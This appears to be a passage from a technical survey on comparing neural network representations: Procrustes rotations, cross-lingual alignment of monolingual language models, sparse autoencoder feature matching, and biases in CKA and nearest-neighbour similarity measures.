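Suppose model A represents two sentences as the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (0, 2) and (−3, 0). The rows of XᵀY are (0, 4) and (−3, 0). In its singular value decomposition, U is the identity, the singular values are 4 and 3, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W equals Vᵀ, a quarter turn anticlockwise. It sends (2, 0) to (0, 2), but it sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which is 2 units short of (−3, 0). The squared error is therefore 4, which matches the formula's 5 + 13 − 2 × 7.

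No rotation can do better, since none can lengthen a vector. A general linear map can also triple the second direction and fit both pairs perfectly. But two pairs like these always determine a two-dimensional linear map exactly, so its perfect fit is not evidence about the models. A third sentence would test both maps. If model A represents it as (2, 1), the rotation predicts (−1, 2) in model B and the linear map predicts (−3, 2).

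### What a rotation preserves

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a researcher can use the same rotation to map concept directions computed as differences of means or taken from logistic-regression weights. Affine maps can also stretch and shift the space, and neural networks can bend it. For vectors of 768 entries, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, an affine map has 590,592, and a network with one hidden layer of the same width has about 1.2 million. The best affine map always fits the pairs used for fitting at least as well as the best rotation, but its success supports a weaker claim because it may have changed the angles between concepts.

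*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes relative representations, which avoid fitting a map by replacing an input's coordinates with its angles to a fixed set of anchor inputs. If two models differ only by a rotation, each input has the same angles in both. The method still needs paired data, since both models must use the same anchors.

### Why a good fit can come from noise

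Suppose X holds 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions and Y holds another 100, drawn independently, so the points in each pair are unrelated. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, here 0.01, so the points in each cloud are almost at right angles to one another. They also lie at almost the same distance from the origin. Each cloud is therefore close to the same rigid shape, 100 perpendicular spokes of equal length, and some rotation maps one cloud almost exactly onto the other. For n points, the remaining squared error is about n/(2d) of the target points' total squared length, here 0.5%, so by this measure the rotation explains 99.5% of one noise cloud from another.

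The failure shows up on a 101st pair. The rotation maps the new point almost at right angles to its partner, with a squared error of about twice the partner's squared length.

More data weakens the effect but does not remove it. With 4,000 pairs of random points in 768 dimensions, the best rotation still gives an average cosine of a little over a third between the mapped points and their partners in the pairs used for the fit. Researchers therefore need to measure alignment on held-out pairs.

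One further control is to pair the vectors at random, refit the rotation and repeat the test. Any score that remains after shuffling comes from the general shape of the clouds of vectors, such as a large component that all the vectors share, rather than from the inputs' meanings. Another is a retrieval score, the share of held-out inputs whose mapped vector is closer to its own partner than to any other candidate. With 1,000 candidates, chance is 0.1%. A map that sends every input close to the average vector can have a moderate squared error, but its retrieval score will be near chance.

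### Rotations between languages

Mikolov and colleagues fitted an unrestricted linear map from English to Spanish word vectors. In 2015, Xing and colleagues scaled every word vector to the same length and restricted the map to rotations, and the translations improved. Most later studies found that the restriction makes the maps more accurate and stable. By 2018, Lample, Conneau and colleagues could find a rotation without a dictionary. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, they trained a map until a second network could no longer distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors. This can work only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape, a property the field calls isomorphism.

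Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić challenged that assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). The method did poorly when the two corpora covered different subjects, and on languages such as Finnish and Estonian, whose grammar differs greatly from that of English. Even for English and German, the graphs that link frequent words to their nearest neighbours did not match.

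*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020), by the same three researchers, traced most of the variation in how well language pairs align to corpus size and training length, with a smaller role for differences between the languages. A failed alignment between distant languages may therefore mean that they divide up the world differently, or it may be a dataset artifact, as a successful alignment can be. A fair comparison of languages needs models trained on similar amounts of data.

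### Language models that share no language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, made such a comparison with Goldfish, a family of small language models that were each trained on text in a single language. Their main analysis covered nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and used models with 125 million parameters, each trained on about 1,000 MB of text. The models share an architecture but have separate vocabularies, weights and corpora. The researchers classified 5,000 lines from each corpus by language and found that at most 0.1% were English in any of the eight non-English corpora.

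The models were first compared on translations of the same sentences using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. On one set of translated sentences, the average over all 36 language pairs was 0.78 at the last layer, and it fell to 0.17 when the sentences of one language were shuffled. For individual words matched to their translations, the average was 0.38, and it fell to 0.03 with shuffling.

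The detailed results give some support to both sides of the isomorphism debate. CKA was lower for pairs of languages that differed more in syntax (a rank correlation of −0.64), but it was also lower for models that predicted their own language less well (−0.43). It rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 MB, though part of that rise may come from model size, since the models trained on 5 and 10 MB had only 39 million parameters.

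The result also held for five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, with an average CKA of 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. This comparison is less controlled. For example, the English and Chinese models share an architecture, and the Polish one uses the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. If the Polish model's training also started from Qwen2.5's weights, the model is not strictly monolingual.

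Zhou and colleagues then fitted maps between the Goldfish models. They had about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair and held out a fifth for testing. The table gives averages at the last layer. In the harder retrieval test, the candidates also included the sentences used to fit the maps.

| Map | Correct translation is nearest, held-out candidates | Correct translation is nearest, all candidates | Mean squared error |
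|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

Noise cannot explain these scores, because the rotation was fitted without the test sentences. Scores were even higher in the middle layers, at 98.7% for English to Russian and 92.2% for English to Arabic, even among all candidates.

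The affine map had a lower error than the rotation on held-out sentences, so simple overfitting does not explain its worse retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the error that the maps minimise and what retrieval requires. A least-squares map shrinks any direction that it cannot predict well, because guessing near the average gives a smaller error than guessing far from it and being wrong. Shrinking, which a rotation cannot do, lowers the error but also removes differences that could distinguish similar sentences.

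The rotation can retrieve the right sentence without accurately reproducing its target vector. At layer 8, where retrieval was near its best, the remaining error was 79–93% as large as the target vectors, compared with 100% for a map that sends every sentence to zero. The rotation gets a few important directions right and most of the others wrong, which is enough to pick out one sentence among thousands. For four language pairs, 88–93% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions along which the target vectors vary most.

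Zhou and colleagues argue that an error of this kind can be large and still not matter, if it falls along directions that don't affect the model's output. But activations can vary little along a direction across ordinary sentences even when that direction does affect the output. Few of these sentences are likely to involve deception or a refusal, for instance, so a direction for either could lie in the poorly aligned part of the space. Anyone moving such a direction between models would have to test it specifically.

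### Patching one language's facts into another

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether one model can use another model's activations after the rotation. In the transfer from English to German, they ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saved its activations at the last token of the country's name. They then ran the German model on a German prompt about a different country. They replaced its activations at the last token of that country's name with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer through the final one. They counted the patch as a success if it raised the probability the German model gave to Paris.

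The experiment used 30 countries, which make 870 ordered pairs, and inserted English activations into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. The rotated activations succeeded in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. The practical ceiling was 76–98%, the success rate of activations from the target model itself, which need no rotation. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations less than half the time. The rotations were fitted to vectors that summarise whole sentences, yet they also worked, without refitting, on single words in the middle of a prompt.

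The researchers repeated the test from English to German with seven kinds of fact, always starting the patch at layer 2.

| Fact | Pairs | German model's own activations | Rotated English activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
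| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotation beats random vectors in every row, but the last two rows are weak evidence. Each row's 56 pairs come from only eight facts, and the rotated activations exceed the supposed ceiling. The 870 pairs about capitals likewise reuse 30 countries, so intervals that treat the pairs as independent understate the uncertainty.

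The main result is also inflated because the researchers picked the starting layer that scored best for each target language. German reached 85% with its best layer and 79.7% with the fixed layer, so the choice matters, but the effect appears without it.

The criterion for success is a bigger weakness. Zhou and colleagues write that the patch flips the prediction, but they count any rise in the probability of the new answer. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would count, even if the German model still named the original capital. They rejected the affine map because it often raised the probability of the original answer more than that of the new one, but the success rates for the rotation do not include this stricter comparison.

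The models in these experiments have no common vocabulary, shared weights or joint training, so cross-lingual alignment does not require any of these. But the corpora may still overlap in content. A check for English text will not detect a German article translated from English, and web text in all nine languages covers many of the same people and events.

The evidence is also limited, because the fit needs thousands of translated sentences, the patched models are small, and the facts are simple ones about famous places and people. The study supports a shared geometry for sentence meaning and for some facts, up to a rotation. It did not test a direction for truth, sentiment or refusal.

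### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare models one feature at a time. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired their features by correlation, as Wang and colleagues did. They then used two measures that ignore rotations to compare how the paired features' decoder directions are arranged. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations that correlate strongly across the two models, so it also tolerates stretching. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between features, which stretching would change.

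SVCCA similarity between features from a middle layer of each of two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Representational similarity analysis gave only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. Both scores are far above chance, but the low second score suggests that a rotation alone would align the features poorly.

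These scores cover only a selected minority of the features. Lan and colleagues removed features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, then kept only pairs whose features share a keyword among their five most activating tokens. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. Because the filter favours features that respond to the same words, the result shows that such features are arranged similarly in both models, but not that most features have a counterpart.

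In their baselines, random pairings of 228 time-related features scored 0.05 on SVCCA, while random pairings of 24 emotion features scored 0.15, because a small set is easier to align by chance. The correctly paired emotion features scored 0.83.

A stricter baseline would repeat the search for partners on shuffled data to measure how good the matches can get by chance. Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed this for the Goldfish models in *Linguistic Universals*, with translated sentences replacing the shared text, but had no results yet.

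### An autoencoder that works only after a rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one model directly to another. The models were nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed only in their random seed. Pythia-70m is a language model with 512-entry activations. McCann also used a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

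Without a rotation, the autoencoder failed on the other Pythia models. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative in most of the network. After a Procrustes rotation of the activations, the average rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Rotation also helped within a single training run. At one layer of one Pythia model, an autoencoder moved between an early and a late checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 before the rotation and 0.73 after it.

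The rotation R between two seeds looked random. For any orthogonal matrix, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2tr(R). A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with d = 512 its distance from the identity should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The average distance was 31.99. We would expect this if the residual stream has no preferred axes and each model settles on its own axes. It is not evidence that the models share anything, because a rotation fitted between two sets of random points would look just as random.

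The recovery after the rotation is better evidence, but a high explained variance is easy to achieve. In the tiny transformer, McCann fed the autoencoder random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94–0.98. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the explained variance, even if the features responded to different things.

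The results were weaker on a harder test, which measured whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both models. The average correlation between a feature's activations on two Pythia models was 0.01–0.08 before the rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it. At the best layer, about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5. In the tiny transformer, the effect of removing a component from one model predicted the effect in another with a correlation of only 0.52–0.69, even after alignment. These figures suggest that the match is only partial, although McCann concludes that the models compute the same function up to a rotation.

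There is less evidence on steering. Without a rotation, steering vectors from one Pythia model changed another Pythia model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer. The measure was KL divergence, which gives the size of a change but not its direction, so the result does not show that a vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them but reports no experiment that does so. McCann's post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

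### The puzzle of the matching decoders

McCann reports that a separate autoencoder for each Pythia model produced decoder directions that matched closely across models without any rotation. In the middle layers, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91–0.93. This result is also hard to reconcile with random rotations.

If the models' axes differ by a random rotation, a shared feature should point in unrelated directions in the two models. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. McCann's autoencoders had eight features per dimension, and the best of 4,096 random matches would reach only about 0.16. A decoder's directions add up to the model's activations, so if the features are the same and the axes rotate, the decoder has to rotate with them. This contradicts McCann's explanation for the conflict, which is that the decoders match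 while the encoders read from rotated axes.

The agreement is also higher than researchers usually find within a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random seed, and just 30% of the features recurred. The research group EleutherAI found 53% for two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both counts require a cosine above 0.7 in the encoder and the decoder, which is stricter than McCann's average. Smaller autoencoders and smaller models also tend to agree more, according to the paper's 2025 version. Still, autoencoders trained on two different models should not agree more than autoencoders trained on the same model.

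Shared weights between the language models cannot be the reason. In one group of the tiny transformers, McCann froze the input and output weights at the same values, but the Pythia models had no such link. A more likely explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and moved little during training. Their decoders would then match whatever the models had learned. McCann does not say how the autoencoders started, so this remains a conjecture, but other findings make it plausible:

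- **Decoders can work without moving far.** *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose decoder directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well on standard tests, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90.
- **Decoders settle late.** Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the decoders were still no more alike than random ones, and their similarity kept rising for over 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise found decoder similarity within 1.5% of the random level after limited training.
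- **The training was small.** McCann used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all, to train and evaluate the Pythia autoencoders.

None of this undermines the main finding that the rotation restores reconstruction, because that finding does not depend on the cosines. It also does not affect Lan and colleagues' results, because they used measures that rotations do not change, although McCann lists their study among those that rely on decoder cosines.

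To tell whether the cosines come from shared features or shared starting weights, McCann could rotate one model's decoder directions by R and compute the cosines again. If the models share features, the directions should match poorly before the rotation and well after it. Shared starting weights should produce the opposite pattern.

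## Centered kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour agreement

Procrustes alignment produces a map that can carry a concept direction from one model to another. Many studies only need a number for how similar two models are, so they use measures that don't fit a map. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which became popular after Kornblith and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. Most of the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis is about such similarity scores.

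### How linear CKA works

As before, X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same n inputs, one input per row, but the models may now have different widths. The researcher first subtracts each column's average, so that both clouds of points are centred on zero. Then, for every pair of inputs i and j, Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of their vectors in the first model and Lᵢⱼ the dot product in the second. A dot product is positive if the two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products:

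CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

If each model produced a single number per input, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two models' numbers. For example, if one model gives "cat" and "dog" a value of 1 and "car" a value of −2, while another gives "cat" and "car" a value of 1 and "dog" a value of −2, the correlation is −0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

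Rotating either cloud or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction can change the score. If a cloud has two equally important directions and a second model stretches one of them tenfold, the CKA is 0.71. CKA therefore tests for a match up to a rotation and a change of scale. Even two models with identical outputs can have a low CKA score, because their last layers may differ by any invertible linear map.

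### Unrelated models can score 0.8

Unrelated models rarely score zero. Suppose two models of width d produce independent Gaussian noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The matrix XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, and its square averages about n, so the numerator is about nd². In the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, which contribute dn² once squared. The off-diagonal entries, roughly d² of them, again have squares of about n and contribute nd². Hence ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), as is ‖YᵀY‖², and the chance level is about

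nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d / (n + d).

With 4,096 dimensions, the CKA between two sources of pure noise is 0.8 on 1,024 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000 inputs. It is high with 1,024 inputs for the same reason that a rotation can fit noise.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a similar approximation for models of unequal width. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Under their approximation, the chance level ranges from 0.07 to 0.71 across those widths.

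Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. The derivation then gives a chance level of γ/(n + γ), where γ is the effective number of dimensions (the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the separate directions). With γ = 50 and n = 1,024 inputs, chance is about 0.05. Two models seldom have the same γ, so the safest way to find the chance level is to shuffle one model's inputs, as Zhou and colleagues did for their monolingual models.

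The inflation also affects models whose representations are partly similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple case where the true CKA is below 1, the measured score approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. Raw CKA can therefore rank two wide models as more alike than two narrow ones, even when both pairs are equally similar.

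### Removing the bias

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables. Kᵢᵢ is the squared length of an input's vector, which is positive in every model, so the products KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ raise the score even if nothing else matches. Debiased CKA starts from the uncentred dot products and sets the diagonals to zero, which gives tables K̃ and L̃. It then replaces the sum Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ with

[Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

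where rᵢ and sᵢ are the totals of row i in K̃ and L̃. The other two sums in the formula for CKA change in the same way. For unrelated models the result is close to zero and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on real data by comparing image classifiers with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high, but it barely fell when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly ordered recordings, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG. Relying on ordinary CKA would therefore have meant reporting a similarity to the MEG recordings without evidence for it.

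The debiased score is too low if researchers observe only some of a network's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive the size of this error in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. By their formula, two perfectly aligned systems with 300 effective dimensions score about 0.40 if the researcher records 200 units from each. This matters mostly for brains, since a researcher can record every activation of an open model, but it would also affect a study that compares a few hundred neurons sampled from a model.

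### A few directions decide the score

Neither version of CKA treats all directions equally. Koepke and colleagues make this explicit by writing the score in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a model's activations vary most:

CKA = Σ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ².

Here aᵢ is the first model's variance along its component i, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared variances of all its components, and bⱼ is the same quantity for the second model's component j. The term cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along those two components. A direction that both models share thus counts in proportion to the product of its variances in the two models. A direction with 50% of the variance in each model counts 2,500 times as much as a concept with 1% in each, because the products are 0.25 and 0.0001.

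Suppose that in each of two models, writing style accounts for 50% of the variance and truth for 1%. The remaining 49% is spread over 490 directions that each account for 0.1% and are unrelated between the models. With unlimited data, the scores would be as follows.

| What the models share | CKA |
|---|---|
| Style and truth | 0.9980 |
| Style but not truth | 0.9976 |
| Truth but not style | 0.0004 |

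Two models can therefore have a high CKA even when a concept is missing, or a CKA near zero even when they share it. A linear probe for truth could work perfectly in both models of the last row, because it only needs true and false statements to be well separated along some direction, even if that direction accounts for very little of the variance.

Real models show a similar concentration. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on images and long captions. The top three components held 27% and 31% of the two models' variance but carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding all the other components changed CKA by only 0.01, but it lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.55 on a rank-based version of representational similarity analysis, which compares how the models order all pairs of inputs by distance. The smaller components contained some signal,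 since pairs of vision models agreed on them, and so did pairs of language models.

A researcher studying truth could instead use pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that makes one of them false, and compare the differences between the paired activations. This gives a larger share of the variance to truth, but also to anything that changes along with it, such as how likely the text is.

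A small group of unusual inputs can dominate the score in the same way. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points, and that someone could use this to raise or lower the score without changing what the network does. For example, suppose activations vary equally along 100 directions and typically lie 10 units from their average. If a tenth of the points move 30 units the same way along one direction, CKA between the original and altered activations is 0.12, even though the output stays the same if the next layer ignores that direction.

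High scores between models that share very little are a bigger problem for universality claims. Suppose two models have otherwise unrelated representations, but each shifts the same tenth of the inputs by 30 units along its own direction. With unlimited data, they score 0.96. That tenth might be prompts in another language or with a different template. A debiased estimator does not help, because the two models really do share this distinction.

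### Testing the measures against probes

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed choosing between similarity measures by experiment. A good measure should respond only to changes that affect what a representation is useful for. In one test, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a measure as detecting the deletion once the distance it gave between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of a BERT trained from another random seed. They also tracked the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment, which was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for chance.

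| Measure | Components deleted before it noticed | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted canonical correlation, a relative of SVCCA, gives more weight to the combinations of units that account for more of the activations. It detected the damage soonest but failed a different test. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did best on this test and worst at detecting the damage, probably for the same reason. It depends almost entirely on the largest components, which are the ones that models with different seeds are most likely to share.

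Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance tracked differences in function over a larger set of networks. Procrustes distance did consistently well, but on one set of models, which differed in their accuracy on unusual data, no measure did significantly better than chance. These results favour Procrustes distance as a default, but it too has a chance level that rises with width.

### Comparing neighbours instead of distances

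Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, found only a weak trend with CKA and relied on mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. For each input i, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in the first model, N₁(i), and in the second, N₂(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n inputs:

(1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

If two models are unrelated, each neighbour on one model's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other model's list, where n is the number of inputs. This is the chance level for the score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is just under 0.01, whatever the models' width. The score depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how close they are.

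This makes neighbour agreement much less sensitive than CKA to groups of unusual inputs. The two unrelated models that score 0.96 on CKA because they separate the same tenth of the inputs from the rest would score only about 0.02 on neighbour agreement with 1,024 inputs. But neighbour agreement is also insensitive to small concepts. Distances add up the differences along all directions, so a concept with 1% of the variance has little influence on which inputs are neighbours.

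### Do models agree more when they fail?

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses both measures to argue that language models process inputs in similar ways but don't reason in similar ways. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. Most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

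The central result is that the models' representations were more similar on harder problems. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same, 0.062, with the two largest models included. If models converge because they learn to represent reality correctly, we might expect their representations to be more similar on the problems that more of them solve.

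The scores come from ordinary CKA with more dimensions than problems, so chance may inflate them. The difference between 201 and 224 problems accounts for at most 0.027 of the gap if the activations have the same effective dimension in both groups, which they may not. The mix of benchmarks may also differ between the groups, and differences in format between benchmarks produce the kind of high-variance direction that dominates CKA. Within single benchmarks, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics. These average 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap. Usama and Chang attribute the reversal in mathematics to the small number of correct methods for arithmetic, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

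Two other results make it less likely that the gap is only a bias of the measure. Neighbour agreement was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), and its chance level barely differs between the groups. The paper gives these two numbers for k = 5 in one place and for k = 10 in another, so one label must be wrong. In four models without instruction tuning, CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. The easy group was smaller this time, so the bias should have raised its score. The paper reports this gap as 0.117, although the two scores differ by 0.135.

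It is therefore reasonable to conclude that models can have very similar activations on problems they get wrong, and that similarity does not indicate correctness. It is less certain that models are generally more similar when they fail, because the pattern is negligible in one benchmark and reversed in another.

The comparison with untrained models may be the most useful result. Randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Chance could explain part of the 0.864, because when Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with width while their corrected score stayed at zero. But neighbour agreement was also higher for the random models, at 0.592 against 0.435, where chance would give less than 0.01, so untrained models do tend to place the same prompts close together.

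Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. This does not follow, because the scores for untrained and trained models may reflect different properties of the prompts. Similarity between untrained models might come from the words that prompts share, and similarity between trained models from the prompts' topic or meaning. The result does show that a CKA of 0.6, or even 0.86, is no evidence of learned similarity unless untrained models score lower on the same inputs.

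Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, which they interpret as evidence that the models share an encoding stage but generate answers separately. But all the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. The paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 after the split. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the divide is weak evidence about which findings transfer between models.

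Usama and Chang's last argument is that models share information about correctness but do not use it. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's with 66% accuracy. Shuffled labels gave 55%, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the gain was about three percentage points. The probe might achieve that gain by recognising which benchmark a problem comes from, since some benchmarks are easier than others. They also do not describe a map between the models, whose activations differ in width and have unrelated axes, so it is unclear how they applied one model's probe to another.

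Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed 1.5% of answers. That test used only the five problems that all 14 models solved. In a larger test with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, an average of 5.5% of answers changed. Neither test had a control that removed a random direction. We would also expect a small effect if the direction encodes how hard a problem looks, because removing that information need not change the answer. The experiment suggests that this direction matters little, but not that the models' shared representations in general go unused.

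### Correcting for chance and for the choice of layer

Debiasing works only for CKA, and it does not correct for choosing the best of many scores. Gröger and colleagues developed a correction for any measure, based on shuffling. They compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired, then shuffle one model's inputs and recompute it, 200 to 500 times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

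(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. If chance produces scores of up to 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

The choice of layers also needs a correction. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare all pairs and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models give more. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest of the 768 scores, and require the observed maximum to exceed these chance maxima.

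Shuffling removes every connection between the two models' inputs, so a calibrated score above zero is evidence only that the models share some information about the inputs, which may not be a concept. If both models place long captions far from short ones, their score will exceed the threshold even if they have nothing else in common. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If 1,000 test sentences come from ten templates, shuffling them freely makes the threshold too low. Shuffling only within each template avoids this and tests whether the models agree on anything beyond the template.

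Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which came from comparing 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a pair's score and its language model's capability. A strong correlation would mean that more capable language models are more similar to vision models.

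| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour agreement, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour agreement, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only the pairs with DINOv2. The trend in CKA nearly disappears. The trend in debiased CKA, which already corrects for width, disappears completely, so the search over layers probably produced most of the trend that remained after debiasing. The trend in neighbour agreement barely changes.

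All 204 pairs of vision and language models remained significantly similar by both CKA and neighbour agreement after the correction. However, the correction removed most of the evidence that their overall geometry becomes more similar as language models improve. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between close neighbours, and found no similarity above chance for most pairs. They propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

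### Neighbours among millions

Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbour agreement on 1,024 items is a coarse measure. Ten neighbours are about 1% of such a collection. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be the only other vehicles, so two models can agree on them for lack of alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's can be a caption about the same make of car.

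They kept the 1,024 original items as queries and added up to 15 million other items as possible neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and agreement on the single nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Agreement on the nearest 1% stayed about the same however many items were added.

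Part of this fall might be unavoidable, since it is harder to pick the same ten items from 15 million than from 1,024. Relative to chance, agreement rises from about 14 times to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every scale. In their control, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. The fall in cross-modal agreement also persisted when they reselected the best layers for each collection size, tried other models, and replaced the captions in a collection of one million images with descriptions of about 500 words.

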